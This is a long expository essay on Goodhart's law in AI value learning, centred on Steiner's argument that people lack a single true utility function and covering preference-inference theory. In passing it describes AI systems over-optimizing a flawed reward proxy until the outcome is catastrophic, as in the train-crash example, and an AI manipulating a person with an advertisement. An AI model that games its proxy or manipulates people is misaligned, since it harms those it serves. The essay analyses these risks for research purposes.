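# Goodhart's law without a true utility function: optimizing past the point where models of a person agree

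## Goodhart's law and the assumption of a true utility function

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they start optimizing for it. Suppose a school authority wants pupils to get a general education, and scores on a test of 100 questions correlate well with how much pupils know. If the authority then changes its schools in whatever way raises scores, teachers end up teaching the 100 answers and little else, so scores go up while education gets worse. The test score is a proxy, something measurable that people optimize in place of what they want.

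The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, examined Britain's troubled experience with an approach to monetary policy that the authorities had adopted in 1971. In the law's original wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart said in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data* that the law had been "a throwaway line in a speech".

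Most statements of the law contrast the proxy with a fixed target, what people truly want. Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts that began on the AI Alignment Forum in August 2021, tried to state the law without that target. Steiner argues that there are several acceptable ways to model a person, and that the trouble starts when optimization reaches situations where those models disagree about what the person values.

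The question arises in AI because developers can rarely write down what they want as a formula. One response is value learning, which means building an AI that infers what people value from what they do and say, then acts on those inferred values, which serve as the proxy. A simpler, related method is already widely used. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes how the company wanted helpful and accurate answers but found careful human checking too expensive. It therefore trained a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an AI's output, and optimized those predictions instead.

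How badly a proxy fails depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard a search pushes for a high score. OpenAI's simplest case is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the system draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this pressure as the distance between the distribution of chosen answers and the distribution of ordinary ones, in units called nats. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows slowly with *n*, and choosing among 64 answers gives about 3.2 nats. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the AI itself toward higher scores, before true quality began to fall. Best-of-*n* would need roughly 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

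### The standard picture

Here *V* stands for what people truly want and *U* for the proxy. Each is a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. *V* is a true utility function, meaning a single, complete ranking of outcomes that is supposed to capture what a person really values. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who has such a goal but, lacking knowledge, can act only on a proxy metric. The regulator accepts only states whose metric reaches a threshold, and raising the threshold increases the optimization pressure. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

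That can happen in more than one way. Scott Garrabrant's December 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four mechanisms, according to *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place. Garrabrant's later paper with David Manheim formalized and subdivided them.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If *U* equals *V* plus a random error, selecting for high *U* also selects for errors that raise *U*, so the option with the highest *U* usually has a lower *V* than its *U* suggests. For example, the pupil with the top mark in an exam probably knows the subject well but was probably also lucky.

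In extremal Goodhart, very high values of *U* occur only in unusual states, where the relationship seen in ordinary states no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. A link learned in ordinary weather between measured wind and storm damage then breaks down in the most damaging storms.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Test scores correlate with learning because learning raises scores, but a teacher who alters the marks raises scores without increasing learning.

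Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims who learns what the proxy is and exploits it. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it.

These mechanisms differ widely in how much harm they do. In the regressional case, if *V* and the error are independent and both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, an option that scores 4 on the proxy is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. High scores overstate the value of an option, but a higher score still means a higher expected value, so the highest-scoring option remains the right choice. In Garrabrant's extremal mechanism, searching harder can lower *V*. Suppose *U* and *V* are positively correlated, but physical limits confine all possible options to a disc centred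 on zero, with *U* on the horizontal axis and *V* on the vertical. Someone samples options at random and takes the one with the highest *U*. At first, taking more samples improves both *U* and *V*. With enormously many samples, the chosen option lies close to the rightmost point of the disc, where *U* is at its maximum and *V* is zero. The correlation across the whole disc has not changed, but near that point the boundary matters more than the correlation.

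### From a gap to pessimism

This picture makes every attempt at value learning look doomed. An AI learns *U* from a finite record of what people do and say, so *U* will differ from *V* somewhere. A powerful optimizer searches widely for states with high *U*, and it will tend to find states where *U* is high by mistake and *V* is low. Better data makes these mistakes rarer, but a stronger search can still find them. Any *U* that doesn't match *V* exactly will therefore fail eventually, and nobody expects an exact match.

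*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this argument. It assumes a fixed human value function, which developers use to test an AI's value function before release. The AI passes if the two functions rarely differ by more than a set tolerance on randomly drawn states. In a continuous, bounded world, however strict the test, some value function passes it and is still catastrophic, meaning that expected human value falls to its minimum as optimization grows without limit. Roughly, one can build such a function by copying the human one and adding a very thin spike at the worst possible state. Random draws almost never hit the spike, so the function passes the test, but strong optimization drives the AI to that state.

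Their small example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which the trains crash, at 0. A proxy can match the first three values but give the crash 1.0. A maximizer then picks the crash because it has the highest proxy value, even though the proxy is wrong about only that setting.

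Cross and colleagues' theorem shows that a test of this kind cannot rule out disaster, but it does not show that every attempt fails. They state that not all proxies are catastrophic, that their spiked function is not a natural one, and that they have proved nothing about how often training would produce such a function.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, say more about how likely catastrophe is, but they rely on more assumptions. They also begin with a true reward function, and they treat it, the environment and the proxy as random quantities. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy over outcomes tends to cause catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because doing that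 much damage takes competence. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, so even under these assumptions the danger comes from unlimited maximization rather than from using a proxy at all.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the most sweeping recent version. It starts with a developer's intended goal and identifies two sources of error. The written objective misses part of the intention, and training never quite satisfies the written objective because data, model size and computing time are finite. The effect of strong optimization then depends on the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and in particular on its tail, meaning how often extreme values occur. Here the paper draws on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimizing the proxy keeps helping. As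 the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring candidates falls toward zero, and further optimization achieves nothing. Beyond that point, the correlation turns negative and further optimization does harm.

Nobody can write down the intended goal, so nobody can measure these tails or say in advance where the breaking point lies. Maier and colleagues regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. The claim about the default is the weakest step, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and the case for a heavy-tailed discrepancy rests on the informal point that a proxy leaves many aspects of human preference unconstrained. But the recommendation doesn't depend on that claim. If the breaking point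 may be anywhere, a margin of safety makes sense even to someone who doubts that disaster is the usual outcome.

### Steiner's objection

All of these arguments compare the proxy with a *V* that exists before anyone tries to learn it. OpenAI noted in passing that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about, but set this difficulty aside to study a case in which the true objective was available.

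Steiner objects that humans have no such *V*. A person is a physical system that does not contain a finished ranking of all possible worlds for an AI to read out. To say what a person values, one must first choose how to model the person and their surroundings, and different reasonable choices give different values. So "the AI's values differ from the human's true values" does not describe a measurable gap that better engineering could narrow. It is also useless as a standard for judging designs, because no design can match values that do not exist, and so the standard cannot distinguish careful designs from reckless ones.

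Steiner calls the usual version of the law Absolute Goodhart, because it compares a proxy with true values. Steiner's replacement, Relative Goodhart, compares the values inferred through one model only with those inferred through other models. The old arguments about proxies largely carry over, but Steiner takes what seemed to be *U* diverging from *V* under optimization pressure to be sets of inferred values diverging from one another. In this account, a world optimized to be extremely good according to one model of a person is often bad according to others. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner describes success as landing somewhere in a "fuzzy blob of values" that one can reasonably attribute to people, a far larger target than a single point. Steiner presents this as a way to think about bad behaviour in value-learning AI, and says that it does not solve the alignment problem.

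The school test shows why Absolute Goodhart has seemed good enough for so long. Drilling 100 answers is bad on almost any sensible account of what parents and pupils want from a school. The authority plainly misjudged what its policy would lead to, and describing that mistake as a departure from true values does no harm. According to Steiner, most familiar examples of the law are like this. The two versions differ in harder cases, where the accounts conflict and no further fact about the person settles which is right.

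One can accept that humans have no *V* and remain just as pessimistic about optimization. An impossibility argument is stronger if it holds even under the other side's assumptions, and if optimization goes wrong even for people with true values, people without them would seem no better off. Maier and colleagues reason in much this way. They grant that even one individual rarely has a coherent utility function, citing experiments in which people's choices systematically violate the axioms of expected-utility theory, and they infer that any approach based purely on maximization must fail. Yet their account of when optimization breaks down still measures success against an intended goal that assigns each candidate model one score. Steiner can agree with them about pure maximization but disagrees about what follows for milder systems. A cautious system fails if success means exact agreement with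 *V*, but it might succeed if success means staying where reasonable interpretations of a person roughly agree, and one can then ask how cautious it has to be.

LessWrong dates the sequence's introduction to 26 August 2021 and the next three posts to September and November of that year. *Goodhart: Endgame* is the last post. In August 2022 Steiner announced a thorough rewrite. The title is a pun, since Steiner wanted both to lessen the problem and to explain it in terms of its physical parts. When a reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* asked how it compared with the work of Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, Steiner replied that several of its central ideas were more Armstrong's than Steiner's own, including that human preferences are under-defined, that this causes part of what people call Goodhart's law, and that it is acceptable simply to pick a resolution that seems good. Steiner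 thought they differed mainly in method. Armstrong wanted to start building imperfect models of humans with existing tools, whereas Steiner was more interested in new techniques that would let an AI learn the whole structure of those models.

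## Why reading values off a person requires a model of the person

An observer who wants to know what a person values must settle questions that the person's behaviour leaves open. Steiner's first post lists five: what state the environment is in, which physical system counts as the person, how to draw inferences from that system, how to resolve its inconsistencies, and how to extend the results to new situations.

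Suppose an AI watches a woman light a cigarette and tries to infer what she values. It has to account for her surroundings, because her choice means something different if she had nicotine gum in her bag. It must also decide whether her craving is part of her or something that acts on her. What she does, what she says and what a brain scanner records may conflict. If she told her doctor last week that she wanted to stop, the AI must weigh that remark against the cigarette. Her past behaviour also does not directly show whether she would want a harmless cigarette or a drug that removes the craving, if someone invented them.

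Steiner holds that no single way of settling these questions is privileged. Once the observer has chosen a model of the person, the data determine the values, but the observer could have chosen a different model. Steiner uses driving, which carries a risk of death, as a personal example. If Steiner's goal is to survive, driving is a mistake, which cultural habit and a poor intuitive feel for statistics could explain. If Steiner instead drives for roughly sensible reasons, the goal must be something more complicated than survival. Both accounts fit the driving, but an AI that accepted the first would try to stop Steiner from driving.

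### Competent preferences

People still attribute values to one another all the time, mostly with success. Steiner explains this success through prediction. A person has a competent preference if it is very useful, across many contexts, to model them as an agent with that preference. For example, someone competently prefers two bananas to one if assuming this preference reliably predicts their behavior in situations they are likely to meet. Even if they say "I prefer two bananas," the preference is incompetent if their answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which they heard the arguments, and if assuming the preference doesn't help explain their other preferences.

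Steiner suggests that one possible measure is the number of bits of predictive usefulness a model provides over some period, minus the number of bits needed to describe the model. A model provides one bit, a unit of information, each time it doubles the probability assigned to what the person did. If someone chooses between one and two bananas 100 times, an observer without a model treats every choice as a coin toss and needs 100 bits to record the results. If the person takes two bananas 95 times, an observer who expects that rate needs only about 29 bits, a saving of 71. If the model takes 20 bits to describe, its score is about 51. If the person takes two bananas only 55 times, the saving is less than one bit, which is less than any useful description would take.

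A preference can be competent even if the person never gets what they want. When a reader asked what it means to violate a competent preference, Steiner considered that the reader might be worried that "prefers two bananas, except when the AI gives them one" could predict how many bananas the person ends up with even better than "prefers two bananas" does. Steiner replied that competence depends on how well and how economically the model predicts, not on how often the person is satisfied. Someone who has received one banana at a time all their life can still competently prefer two if that preference helps explain how they have reacted.

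Choosing the model that scores best at predicting a person might select a model of nerves and muscles that contains no preferences. Steiner therefore considers only agent-shaped models, which describe the person as having goals and acting on them. These models also need some human limitations. Steiner could physically make the movements that would produce a cure for cancer, but not making them doesn't mean Steiner is in favour of cancer. For now, people have to use common sense to decide which actions count as available, and Steiner ties this decision to meta-preferences, which include people's preferences about how others should model them. Steiner admits that the definition of an agent-shaped model is "somewhat magical", meaning that it relies on steps that ought to be possible but that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

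Competent preferences are also more limited than a true utility function. Steiner compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes some systems well under some conditions but does not explain all of physics. One person can have competent preferences that conflict, such as wanting both bacon and a slim figure. Any future violates some of these preferences, so an AI cannot simply avoid violating them. Often, though, almost all the evidence favors one side. Steiner calls these preferences one-sided, and they cover most textbook cases of Goodhart's law, such as the case of the dolphin trainers who obviously wanted a clean pool. They don't help when an AI produces work that people cannot competently judge, because nobody then has a competent preference against the output, even if something has clearly gone wrong.

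Competence also doesn't measure importance, since a person may care deeply about an ideal they understand only vaguely, yet trade trinkets far more consistently. A score based on prediction will be higher for the trinkets because it ignores how the person feels. Steiner doubts, however, that a preference can matter much if it is useless for predicting the person who holds it. This is debatable, since a person might care most about situations they have not yet faced.

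### Why simplicity does not select the sensible reading

Steiner's score combines accuracy with simplicity, which is how scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had already shown that this combination cannot identify a person's values. They split a person into two parts. The reward function *R* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that determines what the person does in each situation, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person if *p*(*R*) is the policy the person follows. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the AI already knows the full policy.

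Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A small example shows how far apart the readings can be. Ana's canteen serves salad and cake. When she orders the day before, she picks salad, and when she orders at the counter, she picks cake. These are the only two situations, and she never varies. An AI that wants to give her what she values could read her in any of these ways:

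| Reading | What Ana values | How she chooses | Best lunch, ordered ahead | Best lunch, at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Whatever she picks is worth 1, the alternative 0 | Takes the higher value | Salad | Cake |
| Anti-rational | Whatever she picks is worth −1, the alternative 0 | Takes the lower value | Cake | Salad |
| Indifferent | Everything is worth 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Either | Either |
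| Weak-willed | Salad is worth 1, cake 0 | Takes the higher value, but yields to temptation at the counter | Salad | Salad |
| Over-dutiful | Cake is worth 1, salad 0 | Takes the higher value, but orders what looks respectable when planning ahead | Cake | Cake |

Every reading predicts both of Ana's choices perfectly. Observing more lunches would not help, because the AI already knows what she will order. Observing her in more kinds of situations might well separate the weak-willed reading from the over-dutiful one. It would not rule out the rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings, because Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct all three for any policy, however many situations it covers.

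This problem is worse than the familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer who watches it in many different environments can work out its reward up to an added constant and a change of scale, which are harmless. If the agent's degree of rationality is also unknown, observing it in more environments may not help, and the AI could lose a lot of value. Regret is the value an AI loses by following its policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible.

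A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd readings. Simplicity in the paper means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings are all close to this minimum, because each adds little more to the policy than a short instruction such as "take the highest value" or "ignore the values". For any compatible pair, reversing both every value and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so a sensible account of a person's values is about as simple as its exact opposite.

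These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages that can briefly express operations such as "reverse" and "take the highest". They also tried other measures. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three simplest readings, but it should still allow mixtures, such as one in which the person is indifferent in some situations and rational in the rest.

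They also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, though this is a conjecture. A sensible pair has to include the size of each bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an account of what those people really wanted to pay needs a number for each. It also needs judgments about which behaviour counts as bias, and these differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. If simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite, an AI that has to act on one of them cannot use simplicity to choose.

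A normative assumption fills the gap. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's term for a belief about which values are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can derive from observation alone. People clearly share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Steiner's restriction to agent-shaped models with human limitations is one of these assumptions. It excludes the indifferent Ana, who has no preferences, and presumably the anti-rational Ana, who isn't a recognizable sort of person. So Steiner's definition relies mostly on the part that Steiner calls magical, and comparatively little on the arithmetic of bits.

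Looking inside the person might reduce the need for assumptions. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he held it. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That would still require confidence that a variable labeled "cards" represents cards, and nobody has such labels for a human brain.

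The choice of model also determines whether an AI counts as serving someone or manipulating them. Suppose an AI shows a man a manipulative advertisement and he buys the product. Two models of him predict this purchase. In one, he is still rational after seeing the advertisement, so he wanted the product and the AI helped him get it. In the other, the advertisement overrode his judgement without changing what he wanted, so the AI worked against him.

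### How much the assumed model matters in practice

Nobody would build an AI on the anti-rational reading. Engineers usually assume noisy (or Boltzmann) rationality, in which people tend to choose what they value more, and do so more reliably when the difference in value is large. A number β sets how reliable they are. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the option they value more. This model is a rough approximation at best, so it matters whether a roughly right model gives roughly right values.

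*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared inferences that used the correct type of irrationality with inferences that always assumed noisy rationality, in randomly generated decision problems and a driving simulation. Using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of the paper's grid mazes, a short-sighted person can see only the nearer of two rewards and walks to it. An observer who assumes noisy rationality wrongly thinks the person considered both, and so infers that the nearer reward cannot be worth much less than the other.

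Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how fast the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model of the person. They measured the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the behaviour it predicts and the person's actual behaviour. They first showed that when actions vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions but whose reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared distance between the two of more than half the maximum.

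In their illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the observer sees a single choice, 1. Under the assumed model, this shows that the person values high numbers. But the person may value low numbers and wildly overrate a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the two kinds of people behave almost identically overall, yet the observer still infers the opposite of what the person values.

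This construction places the person's quirk exactly where the observer happened to look, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the error in the model, so better models give more accurate estimates of the person's values. The assumption can fail in quite ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues give the example of a nine-square maze in which going up is the best move when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

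Their experiments support the hopeful result. In grid mazes they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often they would slip, and in the video game Lunar Lander they simulated pilots who misunderstood the engines or had too little practice. They also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before travelling far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled piloting would be misled about where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot toward the real players, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank steadily.

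In all these tests, the experimenters fixed the goal in advance, and the observer only had to recover one number. The theorem also assumes that a unique true reward exists. So the results show that better models help recover a goal that is already definite, but they don't show whether increasingly good models of a whole person would converge on one set of values.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) drops most of these restrictions and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It studies the three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimality, noisy rationality and a close variant of noisy rationality. Each includes a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the three can guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale from 0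 to 1, where 0.5 means that the true and inferred rewards are almost unrelated. The same holds for any mistake about how actions lead to outcomes. This happens because, under each model, some very different reward functions produce the same behaviour, and which ones do so depends on the discount factor.

Hong and colleagues found that a small error in the discount factor has only a small effect. The two results are compatible because Hong's team assumed there was no ambiguity and averaged over data, while Skalse and Abate considered the worst case over all reward functions. The effect for real people is probably smaller than in the worst case. But all three standard models assume that people discount at a constant rate, and much research finds that they don't, so in practice the models get the form of discounting wrong as well as the rate.

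Two papers from May 2026 show the same dependence in newer settings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a film fan trying different genres. An observer can see the fan's choices but not their enjoyment. In one model, the fan is a no-regret learner, so their average shortfall from always choosing the best genre shrinks toward zero. The observer can then learn which genre is best by guessing whatever the fan watched last. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee learning how much better that genre is, or how the others compare. In the other model, the fan chooses with Boltzmann noise and has an increasingly accurate idea of their own tastes. The observer can then recover the whole scale of values, up to a constant, from how often the fan picks each genre. An AI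 needs this scale when the favourite is unavailable or when it has to balance one wish against another, but whether it can recover the scale depends on the model of the person.

The larger dataset in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) contains about 29,000 questions that tempt people into known errors of reasoning, each with a sound answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated human raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, then trained language models on the same ratings under different assumptions about β, which represents how reliable the raters are. Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Training with the usual assumption that raters are equally reliable everywhere reduced this to 1.8%. In the other main condition, a second language model judged how likely each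 rating was to reflect a bias, and the researchers lowered β for the suspect ones. The trained model then gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time.

The judge supplied the missing assumption. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognized more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues say they assume people have true preferences that bias can hide, and acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people said. The assumption is fairly safe for their test questions, which have right answers. It is harder for a judge to decide whether Ana's cake is a bias.

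Another approach is to learn from examples how behaviour relates to values. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and training a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour. This avoids writing a model of human error by hand. But someone must first say what the people in the examples wanted, and the method relies on the assumption that behaviour relates to values in the same way on tasks whose rewards are unknown.

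### The same dispute in economics

Economists faced this difficulty before AI researchers did. Welfare economics traditionally judged policies by revealed preference, which assumes that people are better off with whatever they choose. That works only if choices are consistent, and behavioural economists have found a lot of evidence that they are not. One common solution is to look for the preferences people would reveal if they made no mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes this approach for assuming that a perfectly rational agent sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. The approach uses psychology to describe only the shell and takes the agent's rationality for granted. This inner agent closely resembles the true utility function that Steiner rejects.

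Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to do without hidden preferences. They separate a person's options from the ancillary conditions, which are features of the choice that may sway the person but that a policymaker should ignore, such as the moment of choosing, how the options are presented, and which option is the default. They count *x* as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any of these conditions. The resulting ranking can be incomplete, but it never runs in a circle, and no other rule draws more conclusions without overruling some choice the person made.

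The rule doesn't rank salad against cake for Ana, since she picks each of them when the other is on offer. If the canteen also sells a stew that she never orders, the rule ranks both above the stew. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar case, in which someone prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet set in, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", and they prefer to leave the conflict unresolved.

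Bernheim and Rangel's method relies on models more than it appears to. The analyst must decide which details belong to the option and which belong to the conditions under which it is chosen. If every detail were part of the option, no option would ever appear twice, and choices would give no guidance. They propose counting a detail as a condition if it would change when a planner chose for the person, and they accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere. They treat hunger, for example, as part of the person's experience, and therefore as part of the option. If Ana picks cake at the counter because she is hungry by then, her two choices no longer conflict, and the rule endorses both. They also let the analyst discard choices made in confusion, if the analyst can justify doing so. They warn that if no such choices were discarded, a theory that covered every conceivable situation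 might find so many inconsistencies that choice would be almost useless as a guide.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue instead for using a model of the chooser. They consider a policymaker who observes inconsistent choices by people of limited rationality, and compare approaches with and without such a model. They concede that using a model brings problems of its own. With a model, the policymaker can conclude more about Ana. If she gives in to temptation, she is better off with salad, and if she plans her lunches to impress others, she is better off with cake. But the policymaker must commit to an account of how she decides, often on little evidence.

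Like Manzini and Mariotti, Steiner thinks that values appear only through a model. But a one-sided competent preference works much like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, because it yields a verdict only where the evidence agrees. Bernheim and Rangel require agreement among a person's choices under different conditions, whereas Steiner looks for agreement among different models of the person.

### Hard to infer or absent?

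A commenter on Steiner's first post argued that none of this shows what Steiner claimed. The commenter took Steiner to be discussing models that describe a person through beliefs and desires, with adjustable settings for both. It is uncontroversial that no setting will match a person perfectly, the commenter said, and the interesting claim would be that no setting comes close to being good enough. In the commenter's view, Steiner's five choices don't support that claim, because they show only that a good setting is hard to find or define, not that none exists.

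Steiner replied that the argument was mainly against the naive picture in which people have a utility function and one grades an AI by comparing its results with that function. The larger question was how to talk formally about misalignment without assuming a unique standard like this. The commenter agreed that the question was interesting but still found the argument confusing, because Steiner called the naive picture wrong but showed only that it was too hard to apply. Steiner took this as useful feedback that the claim needed to be stated more clearly.

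The commenter is right about the five choices. The planner–reward result doesn't show that good models are absent either, since it shows that many models fit. If no model of a person came close, Steiner's account of competent preferences would fail, because it relies on simple models that predict people well. Steiner's argument requires only that several good models attribute different values to the same person, with no further fact to decide between them. On that reading, the commenter's objection doesn't defeat the argument, although Steiner's statement that humans have no *V* suggests more than the argument shows.

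In a later exchange, another reader pointed out that impossibility results of this kind concern inference from behaviour alone. The reader added that we also know humans evolved by natural selection, which reveals a lot about what they probably want, and that we can study their brains to see how intelligent they are. Steiner answered that knowing about evolution helps only someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want. An observer who has interpreted one case can check that interpretation against others, but the first interpretation needs another source. Alice's poker program supports both points. Its code would reveal far more than her play does, but only to someone who already knew what the variables stood for. Extra evidence can therefore greatly reduce the number of plausible readings, but nobody has shown that it reduces them to one.

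Even if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, partial agreement between models of that person is enough to make some alignment failures definite. This answers a sharper worry from the same reader, that without such a fact there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with the person, and the alignment problem disappears. Ana wants different lunches under the weak-willed and over-dutiful models, but she doesn't want poison under either. An AI that poisoned her would be misaligned under both, even if the dispute over cake were never settled. Under the anti-rational model, Ana always avoids what she values most, so she would want the poison. Calling the poisoning a failure therefore requires a reason to exclude that model.

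## Deciding which models of a person are acceptable

The anti-rational model predicts every lunch that Ana orders, so its predictions give no reason to exclude it. Steiner's account excludes it because Ana would reject it as a description of herself. An acceptable model must predict well for its size and be a description that the person would not reject. The second requirement depends on meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should infer, weigh or extend one's own preferences.

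### What people want from a model of themselves

*Models Modeling Models*, the fourth post of the sequence, uses two of Steiner's pleasures to explain the need for meta-preferences. Steiner likes dancing and likes the taste of sugar, but each statement relies on a different model of Steiner. The first model describes a day in terms of activities, such as dancing, playing computer games or taking the bus. The second describes brief sensations, such as tasting sugar or feeling sandpaper. An AI that combined the two models badly might decide that Steiner should give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar continually.

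Steiner finds it obvious that this would be wrong. One can explain the mistake as balancing two preferences badly, or as violating a single preference in a more detailed model that covers both dancing and sugar. But Steiner doesn't want an AI to use the most detailed model possible, so the AI needs information about how Steiner wants it to model people before it can compare the two plans.

Meta-preferences also cover how to settle conflicts. Steiner imagines an AI that meets many moral questions on which human intuitions seem evenly split, and always picks the answer that leads to the most paperclips. Any one of these decisions is hard to fault, since the intuitions on each side are equally strong, but people would object to the rule itself. If people had a true utility function, an exact tie would mean that both options were equally good, and breaking ties by counting paperclips would do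 no harm.

Whether a habit counts as a want or an affliction also depends on meta-preferences. In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner asked what it means to say that a smoker wants to quit. It might mean that the smoker would take a pill that ended the habit, or it might refer to certain emotions and ways of talking. It might also mean that the smoker, if they were helping to train a powerful AI, would change its code so that it did not count smoking among their real preferences. One of these can be true without the others, since someone may complain every day about smoking and still refuse the pill. In Steiner's view, they share a pattern but no common essence, and meta-preferences are simply some of a person's preferences.

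*Conditional meta-preferences* points out that many meta-preferences are also conditional. Someone may want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. Others would hold on to a belief against strong evidence but drop it if most of their social group did. This is a problem when an AI can influence which arguments a person hears. Armstrong's research agenda, discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), addresses it by admitting a conditional preference only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, would satisfy the condition.

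### The revision loop

An AI needs meta-preferences to choose a model of the person, but it needs a model of the person to infer meta-preferences. Steiner proposes an iterative process. The AI starts with some model, perhaps a crude one, and uses it to infer preferences from what the person says and does. Some of these preferences are about modelling, such as a wish that the AI should not treat cravings as goals. The AI changes how it models the person to respect them. It then infers all the preferences again, including those about modelling, and repeats the process until further rounds change very little.

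Suppose that on Sunday evenings Ana says she wishes she didn't give in to cake at the counter. At lunch, over cake, she says she worries too much about looking respectable when she orders ahead. Her Sunday remarks support the weak-willed model and her lunchtime remarks support the over-dutiful model, so each set of remarks gives the AI a reason to discount the other.

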